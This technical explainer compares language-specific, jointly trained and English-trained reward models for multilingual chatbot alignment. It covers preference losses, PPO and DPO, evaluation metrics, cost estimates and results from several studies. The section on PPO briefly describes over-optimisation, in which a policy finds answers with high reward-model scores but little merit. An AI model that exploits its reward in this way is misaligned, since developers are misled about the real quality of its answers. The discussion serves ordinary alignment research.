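# Separate Reward Models for Each Language or One Multilingual Reward Model

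## Reward models and the ways to cover many languages

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Chatbot developers use these scores to train the language model that writes the answers. Most of the human preference data used to train reward models is in English, but chatbots serve people in dozens of languages, so developers have to decide how to score answers in the other languages. They can train a language-specific reward model for each language or language family, train a single multilingual reward model on preferences in several languages, or apply an English-trained reward model to every language, which needs the least data.

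### How preference training works

The best-known version of the recipe comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with a base model, which had learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next but had not been trained to be helpful. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which people wrote good answers to prompts and the model was trained to imitate them.

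The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and labellers compared them. The comparisons produced preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model on those pairs. In the last step, it trained the fine-tuned model, called the policy from here on, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

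The reward model is a modified language model. OpenAI took its fine-tuned model and replaced the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. A reward model of 6 billion parameters was enough to train policies of up to 175 billion. Because the reward model starts as a language model, it inherits whatever its base model learned about each language, good or bad. OpenAI's data were over 96 percent English.

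### The Bradley-Terry loss

Labels compare two answers, but the reward model has to score one answer at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r(x, answer 1) − r(x, answer 2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, which means minimising, averaged over all pairs,

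loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted preference is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Equal scores give 0.69. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong. (Readers who look up Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, will find the loss there without the logarithm and the minus sign. Minimising that expression would lower the score of the preferred answer, so the form above is the one to use.)

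*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's scores changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. For example, adding 100 to the scores of both answers to a prompt has no effect on either. This matters with many languages because the prompt usually fixes the language of the answer. A reward model could give every Turkish answer a lower score than every Spanish one and still fit the pairs in both languages perfectly. A score of 1.2 in Turkish therefore need not mean the same quality as 1.2 in Spanish, and a developer who filters data in all languages with one cut-off relies on a comparison that the model wasn't trained to make.

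### From scores to a better policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the developer samples n answers from the fine-tuned model, scores them all and returns the top one. This leaves the model unchanged but requires generating n answers for every query.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers and shifts the policy's parameters to raise the average of

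r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. The term with β is a penalty for drifting, and its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model. With β at 0.05, an answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start loses about 0.12 of its reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it trained on. A policy that strays too far can find answers with high scores and little merit. The result is over-optimisation, in which the policy's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls.

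Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. They start from the same penalised objective, whose best policy has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an expression in the policy alone:

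−log σ(β log[π(preferred|x)/π₀(preferred|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x)])

In DPO, the policy trains directly on preference pairs, but a reward model often supplies those pairs. Hong and colleagues had the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, scored the answers with a reward model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for DPO. So a developer who switches to DPO may still have to choose between separate and shared reward models.

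Multilingual pairs also have a problem that English pairs do not, because the two answers can be in different languages. *CroCo* (2026) compared versions of such a DPO dataset in seven languages. Results fell in six of them when the prompt was in the same language as the rejected answer and the preferred answer was in another. The largest drop was 4.7 points, in French.

### The designs as formulas

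Let Dₖ be the preference pairs available in language k, and let Lₖ(φ) be the average Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs for a reward model with parameters φ. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, define a loss for each language in this way. The designs differ in what they minimise:

- Language-specific reward models: for each language k, find φₖ that minimises Lₖ(φₖ), and use φₖ only in language k.
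- Multilingual reward model: find one φ that minimises Σₖ wₖLₖ(φ), a weighted sum over the languages, and use it in all of them.
- English-trained reward model: find one φ that minimises Lₑₙ(φ), the loss on English pairs, and use it in all languages.

With separate parameters, a Korean preference pair can affect only the Korean reward model. (For language families, k stands for a family and Dₖ for all its pairs.) In the weighted sum, every pair updates the same parameters, so Korean pairs may improve scoring in Japanese (positive transfer) or worsen it (negative interference).

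A developer who trains on all the pairs shuffled together implicitly sets each language's weight wₖ to its share of the data. *mR3* (2025), a project that trained reward models on many languages, drew on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. English made up 52 percent of that collection, Polish 10, Russian 7 and Chinese 5, which left about a quarter for the other 122 languages.

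An English-trained reward model is the case of the weighted sum in which English has all the weight. Perhaps for that reason, people often call both it and a jointly trained model a "multilingual reward model", but the two designs differ. If a reward model trains on Korean pairs, Korean speakers' labels shape its parameters. An English-trained model gets no such correction, so its accuracy in Korean depends on its base model and on how closely Korean preferences resemble English ones. The *mR3* models are jointly trained. By contrast, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested existing reward models in 23 languages, and those models had learned their preferences mainly from English. Its results therefore mostly measure how well English training transfers to other languages, and cannot show what joint training would achieve.

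### Why a shared model can work at all

Sharing a reward model across languages depends on a multilingual base model. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning for using a reward model outside its training language. If a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish, a model that can tell good answers from bad ones in English should be able to do the same in Spanish, provided it can process Spanish. The model gains that ability from pretraining on text in many languages, which requires no preference labels. The same ability lets a jointly trained model combine what it learns from preference pairs in different languages.

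Hong and colleagues looked for signs of it inside the models by comparing the lengths of the vectors that represent word pieces in English and four other languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained in one language, the lengths of the English vectors were distributed differently from those of the other languages. In the multilingual Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the distributions were similar across languages. This evidence is indirect, since two vectors can have the same length and represent unrelated things. Comparing policies trained with different reward models is a more direct test, and in some of these comparisons English-trained reward models have beaten those trained in the target language.

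Wu and colleagues expect reward models to transfer less well between languages when good answers depend on culture, and they tested only relatively high-resource languages. If the base model has seen hardly any text in a language, the reward model has little knowledge of that language to draw on, whether or not its preference pairs are in English.

### High- and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of text and labelled data for training, and a low-resource language has little. Many papers take their resource levels from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes. It measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

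| Class | Unlabelled text | Labelled data | Examples | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 |
| 1 | Some | Almost none | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 |
| 2 | Some | A small set | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 |
| 3 | Much | Too little | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 |
| 4 | Nearly as much as class 5 | Less than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 |
| 5 | Very much | Very much | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 |

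These counts date from 2020 and cover all kinds of labels. Preference pairs are much scarcer, and a language with plenty of text may still have few of them. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) drew 4,885 training samples in 14 languages, or about 350 per language, from HelpSteer3 and CARE, two preference datasets annotated by native speakers. By comparison, OpenAI had 33,000 prompts for the InstructGPT reward model, with several answers to each.

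"Low-resource" is also a relative term. Lin and colleagues give Romanian as an example of a low-resource language. M-RewardBench covers Romanian, along with Hebrew, Indonesian and Ukrainian from class 3, but it includes none of the languages that Joshi and colleagues list as examples of classes 0 to 2. A finding about low-resource languages may therefore not apply to Zulu or Lao.

### Pairwise accuracy and win rate

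Pairwise accuracy measures the reward model. Take a set of preference pairs that it did not train on, score both answers in each, and count how often the preferred answer scores higher:

accuracy = (pairs with r(x, preferred) > r(x, rejected)) / (all pairs)

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent on these pairs. A generative reward model, or judge, writes an assessment and then a verdict, which is correct if it matches the label. M-RewardBench measures accuracy on translations of an English benchmark, with about 2,870 pairs per language. Its 2024 scores are no longer the state of the art, because *CroCo* found that the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat the original baselines.

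How accurate a reward model can be depends on how consistent its labels are. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72 percent accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70 percent. An accuracy of 72 percent is close to the best one could expect on subjective chat data like this, though it would be poor on mathematics problems with one right answer.

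Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained policy's answer to a baseline's. A rate of 50 percent means no gain over the baseline. Win rates from studies with different baselines are not comparable, because the rate depends heavily on the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

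The judge may be a person or another language model. In Wu and colleagues' summarisation tests, the language model PaLM-2-L agreed with human judges 65 percent of the time in English and 66 percent in Spanish, about as often as people agreed with each other. This supports using automatic judges in those two languages, both in class 5, but it is weaker support for using them in languages where the judge learned from less text.

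A reward model's accuracy predicts its performance in best-of-n selection better than it predicts the quality of a policy trained with it using PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on its English benchmark and the quality of the answers selected by best-of-n. In PPO experiments with 17 reward models, those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark trained similarly good policies, and some top scorers failed to improve the policy because their base model was different from the policy's. A developer who picks a reward model from a multilingual leaderboard could run into the same problem.

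Part of the explanation is that accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores. A reward model can rank every pair correctly but give nearly identical scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, which leaves the policy with almost no signal about what to change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training slows down in this case. The minimum time for a given improvement scales with the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold. A shared reward model could score answers far apart in English but almost identically in Lao, and pairwise accuracy would not reveal this difference.

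Mistakes also differ in how much they matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes has a negligible effect, and that too low a score for a common, mediocre answer can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to discount harmless errors.

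Those experiments were in English. There is less multilingual evidence, but it is consistent with them. Wu and colleagues studied summarisation in six languages, ranking reward models from different source languages by accuracy and by the win rates of the policies they produced. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.1, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association. Gureja and colleagues did not test whether reward models that score higher on M-RewardBench produce better multilingual policies, and they note that accuracy gains on the original English benchmark did not necessarily lead to better results from PPO.

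## Building separate and shared reward models, and what each costs

### Okapi: a reward model for each language

To build language-specific reward models, developers repeat the InstructGPT recipe for each language. In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this for 26 languages other than English. Eight were high-resource languages, each with more than 1 percent of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Eleven had between 0.1 and 1 percent, and seven, including Tamil, Nepali and Kannada, had less than 0.1 percent.

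The project started from 158,000 English instructions, of which 52,000 came from a public dataset called Alpaca and 106,000 were new ones that a language model generated in the same style. ChatGPT translated them all into the 26 languages. For each language, the team then went through these steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model of 7 billion parameters (BLOOM or LLaMA) on the 52,000 translated Alpaca examples.
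2. Have the fine-tuned model write four answers to each of 42,000 other instructions.
3. Have ChatGPT translate each instruction and its answers into English, then rank the translated answers for correctness, coherence and naturalness, with no ties.
4. Train a reward model on pairs from these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss, starting from the fine-tuned model for that language.
5. Train the fine-tuned model against this reward model with PPO, using the remaining 64,000 instructions.

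A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so each language had up to 252,000 preference pairs, and no person labelled any of them. Lin and colleagues count the data as 42,000 comparisons per language, and in 2026 they trained reward models on 16,000 samples from each language.

The third step used ChatGPT's stronger English, but it hid some of what a Telugu reward model needs to learn. ChatGPT judged naturalness from the English translation, and translation can turn a clumsy Telugu answer into smooth English.

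Lai and colleagues tested the policies on translated multiple-choice questions and did not report the reward models' accuracy. With BLOOM as the base, policies trained on preferences averaged 30.0 percent across the 26 languages on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 28.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning on all 158,000 instructions. The gain was 1.7 points in the high-resource languages and 0.9 in the low-resource ones, where the average after preference training was only 25.6 percent. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the low-resource scores provide little evidence of whether the reward models were any good.

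Models with no preference training soon overtook Okapi's. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) give Aya 23 8B, Cohere's model for 23 languages, as an example. They suspect that Okapi's translated data held its models back, because translation leaves unnatural phrasing and repeating the same items in every language adds little variety.

Aya 23 had a newer base model and different fine-tuning data, and Okapi's PPO stage updated only the top four layers of each policy, so this result can't be attributed to the separate reward models. A single reward model trained on Okapi's rankings would have been trained on the same translated instructions and the same judgements by ChatGPT. Okapi did not include the experiment needed to find out whether separation did any harm, which would be to pool the rankings, train one reward model from the same base, and compare it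 with the separate ones.

### One reward model trained on pooled translations

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a shared reward model and, for comparison, single-language versions. They began with HH-RLHF, an English dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They used a translation model, NLLB-1.3B, to translate the prompts and answers into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu). They then trained the shared model on all ten versions combined, starting from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Because each version contained the same answer pairs, all the languages had about the same weight in the loss.

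The reward model's pairwise accuracy was 63.3 percent in the high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in the low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues give only these group averages, so we can't tell whether Urdu did better than Kamba. A technique for strengthening reward models raised the averages to 65.9 and 49.9 percent.

They then trained policies with PPO and gave them malicious prompts. GPT-4 classified the answers after translation into English. The harmful rate is the share of harmful answers among those that either complied or refused, leaving out irrelevant ones, so lower is better:

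| Training | English | Kamba | High-resource average | Low-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86 | 74 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Supervised, all ten languages | 52 | 73 | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| PPO, shared reward model | 63 | 78 | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| PPO, English only | 60 | 83 | 68.2 | 79.2 |
| PPO, Kamba only | 82 | 78 | 74.6 | 80.8 |

(The paper also lists an improvement of 14.4 points for PPO with the shared reward model in high-resource languages, but its own before and after figures, given here, differ by 11.4.)

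PPO with the shared reward model started from the supervised policy and made it worse in both groups of languages. Pooling the languages is probably not the cause, because PPO on English alone also raised the English harmful rate, from 43 after supervised fine-tuning to 60. The shared and single-language versions ended up with similar harmful rates, at 63 and 60 respectively in English and 78 each in Kamba. This is one of the few comparisons of the two designs that uses the same base model and the same source of preferences. It gives little reason to favour either, though a difference between them would be hard to detect in a setup where PPO did damage everywhere.

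Shen and colleagues attribute the failure in low-resource languages to LLaMA's pretraining, which included very little text in those languages. To test this, they repeated the supervised stage with ALMA, a version of LLaMA 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the result does not show that low-resource pretraining in particular is the bottleneck.

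Poor translation may also lower scores. If NLLB garbles two Kamba answers so badly that a Kamba speaker couldn't say which is better, no reward model can learn the difference, whatever its base model. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models score higher when the benchmark's translations are better, so some of the apparent weakness in low-resource languages may come from the test data.

Okapi trained its reward models on answers that a model had written in the target language, with labels based on English translations of those answers. Shen and colleagues trained their shared reward model on translated answers, with labels that people had given to the English originals. Okapi's labels may miss faults in the original wording, while the shared model may learn what good translated text looks like, which may not be how the policy writes.

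### Choosing the data for 72 languages

*mR3* (2025) used more varied data and tested more design choices. Its generative reward models reason through a rubric (a list of criteria) before giving a score. They learned to do this by imitating GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

The team collected over 3 million examples in 125 languages from six datasets. Two of these, the Chatbot Arena votes and HelpSteer3-Preference, contain people's preferences between answers. The other four cover general knowledge, coding, mathematics and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each example that lacked one.

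Two filters reduced the collection to 441,199 examples. One kept only examples that GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly under each of three choices of language for the instructions and reasoning. The other removed examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged correctly five times out of five, because they were too easy to teach much. The team then took 100,000 of the remaining examples, in 72 languages. They kept all remaining examples from the four smaller datasets and filled the rest mainly with the hardest knowledge and safety questions.

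This process weights each language by how many of its examples pass the filters, without balancing the languages. The first filter probably removes many examples in languages that GPT-OSS-120B handles badly, which are the ones where a reward model needs the most help. The total of 72 languages is also a poor guide to how many human preferences each contributed, since an example may be a mathematics problem with one right answer.

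The three choices of language were English instructions with English reasoning, translated instructions with English reasoning, and translated instructions with reasoning in the target language. Because the training sets contained the same examples, differences in accuracy came mostly from the language. Using English for both was most accurate, followed closely by translated instructions with English reasoning. Reasoning in the target language was least accurate but gained the most from training, after which it beat the untrained models' all-English results. A developer can therefore write one set of English instructions for every language, unless speakers need to read the reasoning. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual quality of the target-language reasoning at 2.78 out of 3 after training, compared with 2.06 for the untrained Qwen3-14B.

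The order of the examples also mattered. The team tried shuffling them, putting English first, sorting them by difficulty, and combinations of these. Sorting from easiest to hardest gave the best results.

On MM-Eval, a benchmark of preference pairs in 18 languages, the 8-billion-parameter mR3 model scored 84.8 percent. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 82.0 percent without reward training, and R3, an earlier reward model trained from the same base on English data, scored 80.0 percent. English training therefore appears to have lowered multilingual accuracy somewhat, while multilingual training raised it. But R3 was trained on 14,000 examples and mR3 on 100,000, so the 4.8-point gap between them reflects the amount and kind of data as well as the language.

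To test mR3 in training, the team used the 14-billion-parameter version to choose preference pairs for DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini across 23 languages rose from 39.1 to 45.2 percent. It rose to 47.0 percent with Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, a larger reward model that was less accurate on average across the preference benchmarks. On a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, however, the policy trained with mR3 scored 68.8 percent and the one trained with Nemotron scored 66.1.

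Checklists are a newer way to share a reward across languages. In *Verifying the Subjective*, Sha and Zhu (2026) judge open-ended answers with a checklist of reasoning steps that apply to every task and criteria specific to the type of task. A model writes a critique that follows the checklist and justifies each point, and the reward combines the quality of the reasoning with whether the answer stays in the right language. They train the policy with group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They report substantial gains in reasoning and answer quality across seven kinds of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages, particularly where conventional reward models deteriorate.

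Checklists are appealing for low-resource languages because they make explicit the criteria that a reward model would otherwise have to infer from thousands of preference pairs. However, the base model must still be good enough in the language to check answers against those criteria correctly. Universal criteria could also miss local expectations that native speakers' labels would capture.

### How thin the human data is

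These projects lean on translation and machine labels because human preference data is so scarce. HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released at the chip maker Nvidia, is among the more careful collections. It has 40,476 samples, each a prompt with two answers and a preference, of which 8,063 make up the multilingual part. Multiplying that total by each language's published share gives the approximate counts:

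| Language | Share (%) | Samples, approx. |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2 | 2,435 |
| Korean | 10.4 | 839 |
| French | 10.1 | 814 |
| Spanish | 10.1 | 814 |
| Japanese | 7.0 | 564 |
| German | 6.2 | 500 |
| Russian | 6.0 | 484 |
| Portuguese | 5.6 | 452 |
| Italian | 5.2 | 419 |
| Vietnamese | 2.4 | 194 |
| Dutch | 2.4 | 194 |
| Polish | 2.2 | 177 |
| Indonesian | 2.1 | 169 |

The number of usable pairs is lower still. Annotators rated how much better one answer was than the other. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the data, they left out samples whose average rating was a tie. Ratings in the multilingual part clustered around a tie, unlike those in the English parts.

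None of these languages is as low-resource as Zulu or Lao. *MENLO* covers far more language varieties, 47 in all, but its 6,423 human-labelled pairs average 137 per variety.

Good labels take a lot of work. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge every sample, kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and discarded samples where those three still differed widely. Annotators for the multilingual part had to be fluent in the language and penalise answers in the wrong language. They also had to justify each choice in English, which presumably ruled out people who speak only Indonesian. The 169 Indonesian samples therefore took about 500 to 850 judgements.

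A separate Indonesian reward model would have to learn from those 169 samples alone, while a shared model would also train on the other 7,900. Having so few samples also makes it hard to tell which design works better. If a developer set aside all 169 for testing and a reward model got 70 percent of them right, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 63 to 77 percent, so the developer could easily miss a real advantage of three or four points for one design.

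### What each design costs

Suppose a developer serves 23 languages with reward models of 8 billion parameters that output a score directly. Each parameter takes two bytes, each language has 10,000 preference pairs, and each answer comes to 500 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes) including its prompt. The costs are then roughly as follows:

| Cost | 23 separate models | One shared model |
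|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 184 billion | 8 billion |
| Storage | 368 GB | 16 GB |
| Training, one pass over the data | 23 runs of 20 minutes | 1 run of under 8 hours |
| Scoring one answer | One pass through 8 billion parameters | The same |
| Labels | 230,000 pairs | 230,000, or fewer if languages help each other |
| Retraining after a change to one language | 20 minutes, then retest 1 language | Up to 8 hours, then retest 23 |

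Storage is where sharing saves the most, and it is also the cheapest item, since 368 GB fits on an ordinary disk. (Adapters, which add a small set of parameters per language to one common model, shrink the total further.)

Training one model or 23 takes the same total compute, because compute depends on how much text is processed. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. The 230,000 pairs contain 230 million tokens, so training takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or just under eight hours on one Nvidia H100 at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second. With 23 models, staff have to check 23 sets of training settings, so the extra cost is mostly their time.

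Token counts vary by language, though. With BLOOM's tokeniser, the Alpaca answers in Okapi averaged 56 tokens in English and 149 in Ukrainian, a language that BLOOM does not officially support. Training or scoring on the same content therefore meant processing over two and a half times as many tokens in Ukrainian. A developer who trains separate models can avoid much of this by choosing a base model whose tokeniser suits each language.

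Memory matters more than disk space when a single policy trains on all the languages at once. Dang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter policies on a machine with eight 80 GB processors, or 640 GB in total. One reward model would take up 16 GB of that, while 23 would take up 368 GB, more than half, before counting the policy itself. A developer who trains a policy for each language, as Okapi did, or scores answers in advance for DPO avoids this problem by loading the reward models one at a time.

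Separately trained reward models can differ in the spread of their scores, so a developer using them to train a single policy has to rescale the scores. Doubling every Korean score, unlike adding a constant, changes the training because it halves the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The policy would then drift further from the reference model in Korean than in other languages. A shared model can also have unequal spreads across languages, but the developer has only one model to check.

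When serving reward models, the choice between direct scores and written assessments affects computation much more than the number of models does. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative reward model needs over 100 times as much computation per judgement as one that outputs a score directly. Scoring two answers to each of 230,000 prompts would take the direct model about two and a half hours on the H100, and the generative one more than 250 hours. Wang and colleagues got their best accuracy by averaging 32 assessments per answer, which multiplies the computation by another 32. The mR3 models and the checklist method both write assessments, so a developer may want to reserve them for labelling DPO pairs or for evaluation, where far fewer judgements are needed. Separate models add a small extra step to serving, which is to detect each prompt's language and route it to the matching model.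 It is unclear which model should score a prompt that mixes Hindi and English.

Annotation is likely to be the largest expense. Three judgements for each of the 230,000 pairs come to 690,000 judgements, while the whole multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference took between about 24,000 and 40,000. Each label costs the same for a shared model, so sharing reduces this expense only if pairs in one language reduce the number needed in another. The size of that reduction has to be measured.

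### The practical case for separate models

The best reason to train separate reward models is that each can start from a base model that is good at its language. A shared reward model has to use one base for every language, even if a better one exists for, say, Korean. In the *mR3* experiments, after training on the same 100,000 examples, the version built on Qwen3-14B scored 86.1 percent on MM-Eval and the one built on DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 81.9. That 4.2-point gap is larger than the 1.7 points that the training added to Qwen3-14B.

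This advantage has two limits. Malik and colleagues found that some accurate reward models failed to improve a policy built on a different base model, and a developer with a single policy and many specialised reward models would run that risk in most languages. The advantage also disappears for languages in which no base model is proficient. Shen and colleagues trained a Kamba-only version from the same LLaMA base as the shared one, and it did no better in Kamba.

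A more dependable benefit of separate models is that they can be updated independently. If Polish users complain that the chatbot is too formal, the developer can collect new Polish pairs, retrain one model and retest one language. With a shared model, the same pairs could shift scores in Czech or German, so the developer has to retest every language, and good test data for most languages is as scarce as training data. A shared model has the advantage when a change applies to every language. With separate models, a new rule about medical advice would need labelled pairs in all 23 languages and 23 training runs, whereas a shared model might learn the rule from pairs in a few languages.

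Separate reward models also keep a fault in one language's scores from affecting another's. Suppose careless labelling causes the Igbo reward model to score long answers too highly. The Yoruba reward model has its own parameters, so its scores are unaffected. But if both reward models train the same policy, the Igbo scores still update parameters that the policy uses in Yoruba, and its Yoruba answers may get longer too. To keep the fault within Igbo, the developer would also need a separate policy for each language, as in Okapi, and would have to store and serve 23 chatbots.

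## Using a reward model trained in one language to judge others

A developer who can't afford preference pairs in 23 languages can collect them in one, usually English, and use the resulting reward model for all of them. In two comparisons from 2024, the English-trained reward model usually did better than one trained in the policy's own language (a same-language reward model). Neither comparison included a low-resource language, though, and later experiments have had mixed results.

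### Summaries in six languages and dialogue in three

Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on human judgements made in each language, without translation. For summarisation they used Seahorse, a dataset of rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Seahorse rates summaries one at a time, so they trained these reward models to classify each summary as good or bad instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. For dialogue they used preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chat transcripts. The base model was mT5-XL (3.7 billion parameters) for summarisation and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for dialogue.

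In each language, they took a supervised fine-tuned policy and tried to improve it with every reward model, including the one from its own language. They used best-of-n selection with 64 samples and, separately, PPO. PPO worked poorly on the dialogue data, so the dialogue results come mainly from best-of-n. Judges then compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned policy, so a 50 percent win rate means no gain. PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 judged all the combinations, and people judged some of the English and Spanish ones.

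The table gives win rates for best-of-n summarisation, with PaLM-2-L as the judge. The last column is for reward models that Wu and colleagues trained on English ratings after translating the rated texts into the policy's language.

| Policy's language | Same-language reward model | English-trained reward model | Trained on translated English data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 | 47.9 |
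| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 | 64.9 |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 | 53.1 |

The English-trained reward model beat the same-language one in all five languages. It also did so with GPT-4 as the judge, though by only 0.4 points in Turkish.

Most of this advantage was specific to English. The 30 pairings of a reward model with a policy in a different language had an average win rate of 58.8 percent, about the same as the 58.7 percent for the six same-language pairings. Without the English-trained reward model, the average for the remaining 25 cross-language pairings falls to 57.6 percent. Some pairings did harm. The Russian-trained reward model produced win rates of 48.1 percent in German and 46.5 percent in English.

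English also had the most data. Wu and colleagues trained on 14,031 summary ratings in English and between 7,679 and 8,741 in each of the other languages. For dialogue they had 22,076 English pairs and only 2,627 Russian ones, so it isn't surprising that the English-trained reward model did better in Russian (59.6 percent) than the Russian-trained one (52.5 percent). The result is useful in practice because developers usually face the same imbalance, but it doesn't show that an English-trained reward model would do better with equal amounts of data.

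The best source language changed under PPO. The Vietnamese-trained reward model was one of the weakest under best-of-n, with a win rate of 46.5 percent in German, but under PPO it produced the best policy in five of the six languages, as judged by GPT-4. This result could not have been predicted from its accuracy on held-out Vietnamese summaries, which was 71.3 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for always guessing the more common rating.

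The human judgements are roughly consistent with these results but too few to settle much. In summarisation with PPO, four of the five foreign-language reward models beat the same-language one for both English and Spanish. The largest lead was 4.8 points, but each win rate came from 250 comparisons and so has a margin of error of about six points. In dialogue, the Spanish-trained reward model had the higher win rate among human judges in both languages, 71.4 to 67.6 percent in English and 56.4 to 52.0 percent in Spanish. The English-trained one had the higher win rate in both when PaLM-2-L was the judge.

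### Translating the training data instead

A developer with English ratings could also translate them and train a new reward model in each target language. Wu and colleagues tried this for all 30 combinations, using Google Translate. The average win rate under best-of-n, as judged by PaLM-2-L, was 57.5 percent, compared with 58.8 percent for applying the original reward model directly. Direct transfer also takes less work, because it needs only one reward model and no translated training data.

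About three quarters of that difference comes from the five combinations with English as the source, where the averages were 58.7 and 64.7 percent. With the other source languages, the two methods performed almost equally well. In Spanish, Russian and Turkish, even translated English ratings produced a better reward model than native ratings, which is another sign that the English ratings were better or more numerous.

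Training a reward model on two languages brought no noticeable gain. Wu and colleagues pooled the English and German ratings, the two best sources under best-of-n, and the resulting model stayed within one point of the English-trained one in every language. They point out that pooling could still be useful if it reliably matches the better of two sources, since the developer would not have to work out which one that is.

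All of these policies had been fine-tuned on examples in their own language. When Wu and colleagues replaced the Turkish fine-tuning examples with translated English ones, the win rate with the English-trained reward model fell from 67.2 to 47.1 percent. To find out why, they translated the Turkish examples into English and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the same articles and summaries. The win rate was then 61.7 percent. So most of the fall came from the different mix of texts in the English examples (with a larger share of how-to articles and less news, for instance), and a smaller part came from translation errors. With PPO, translated examples often did little damage, but in some languages the policy broke down completely.

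### The same preferences in five languages

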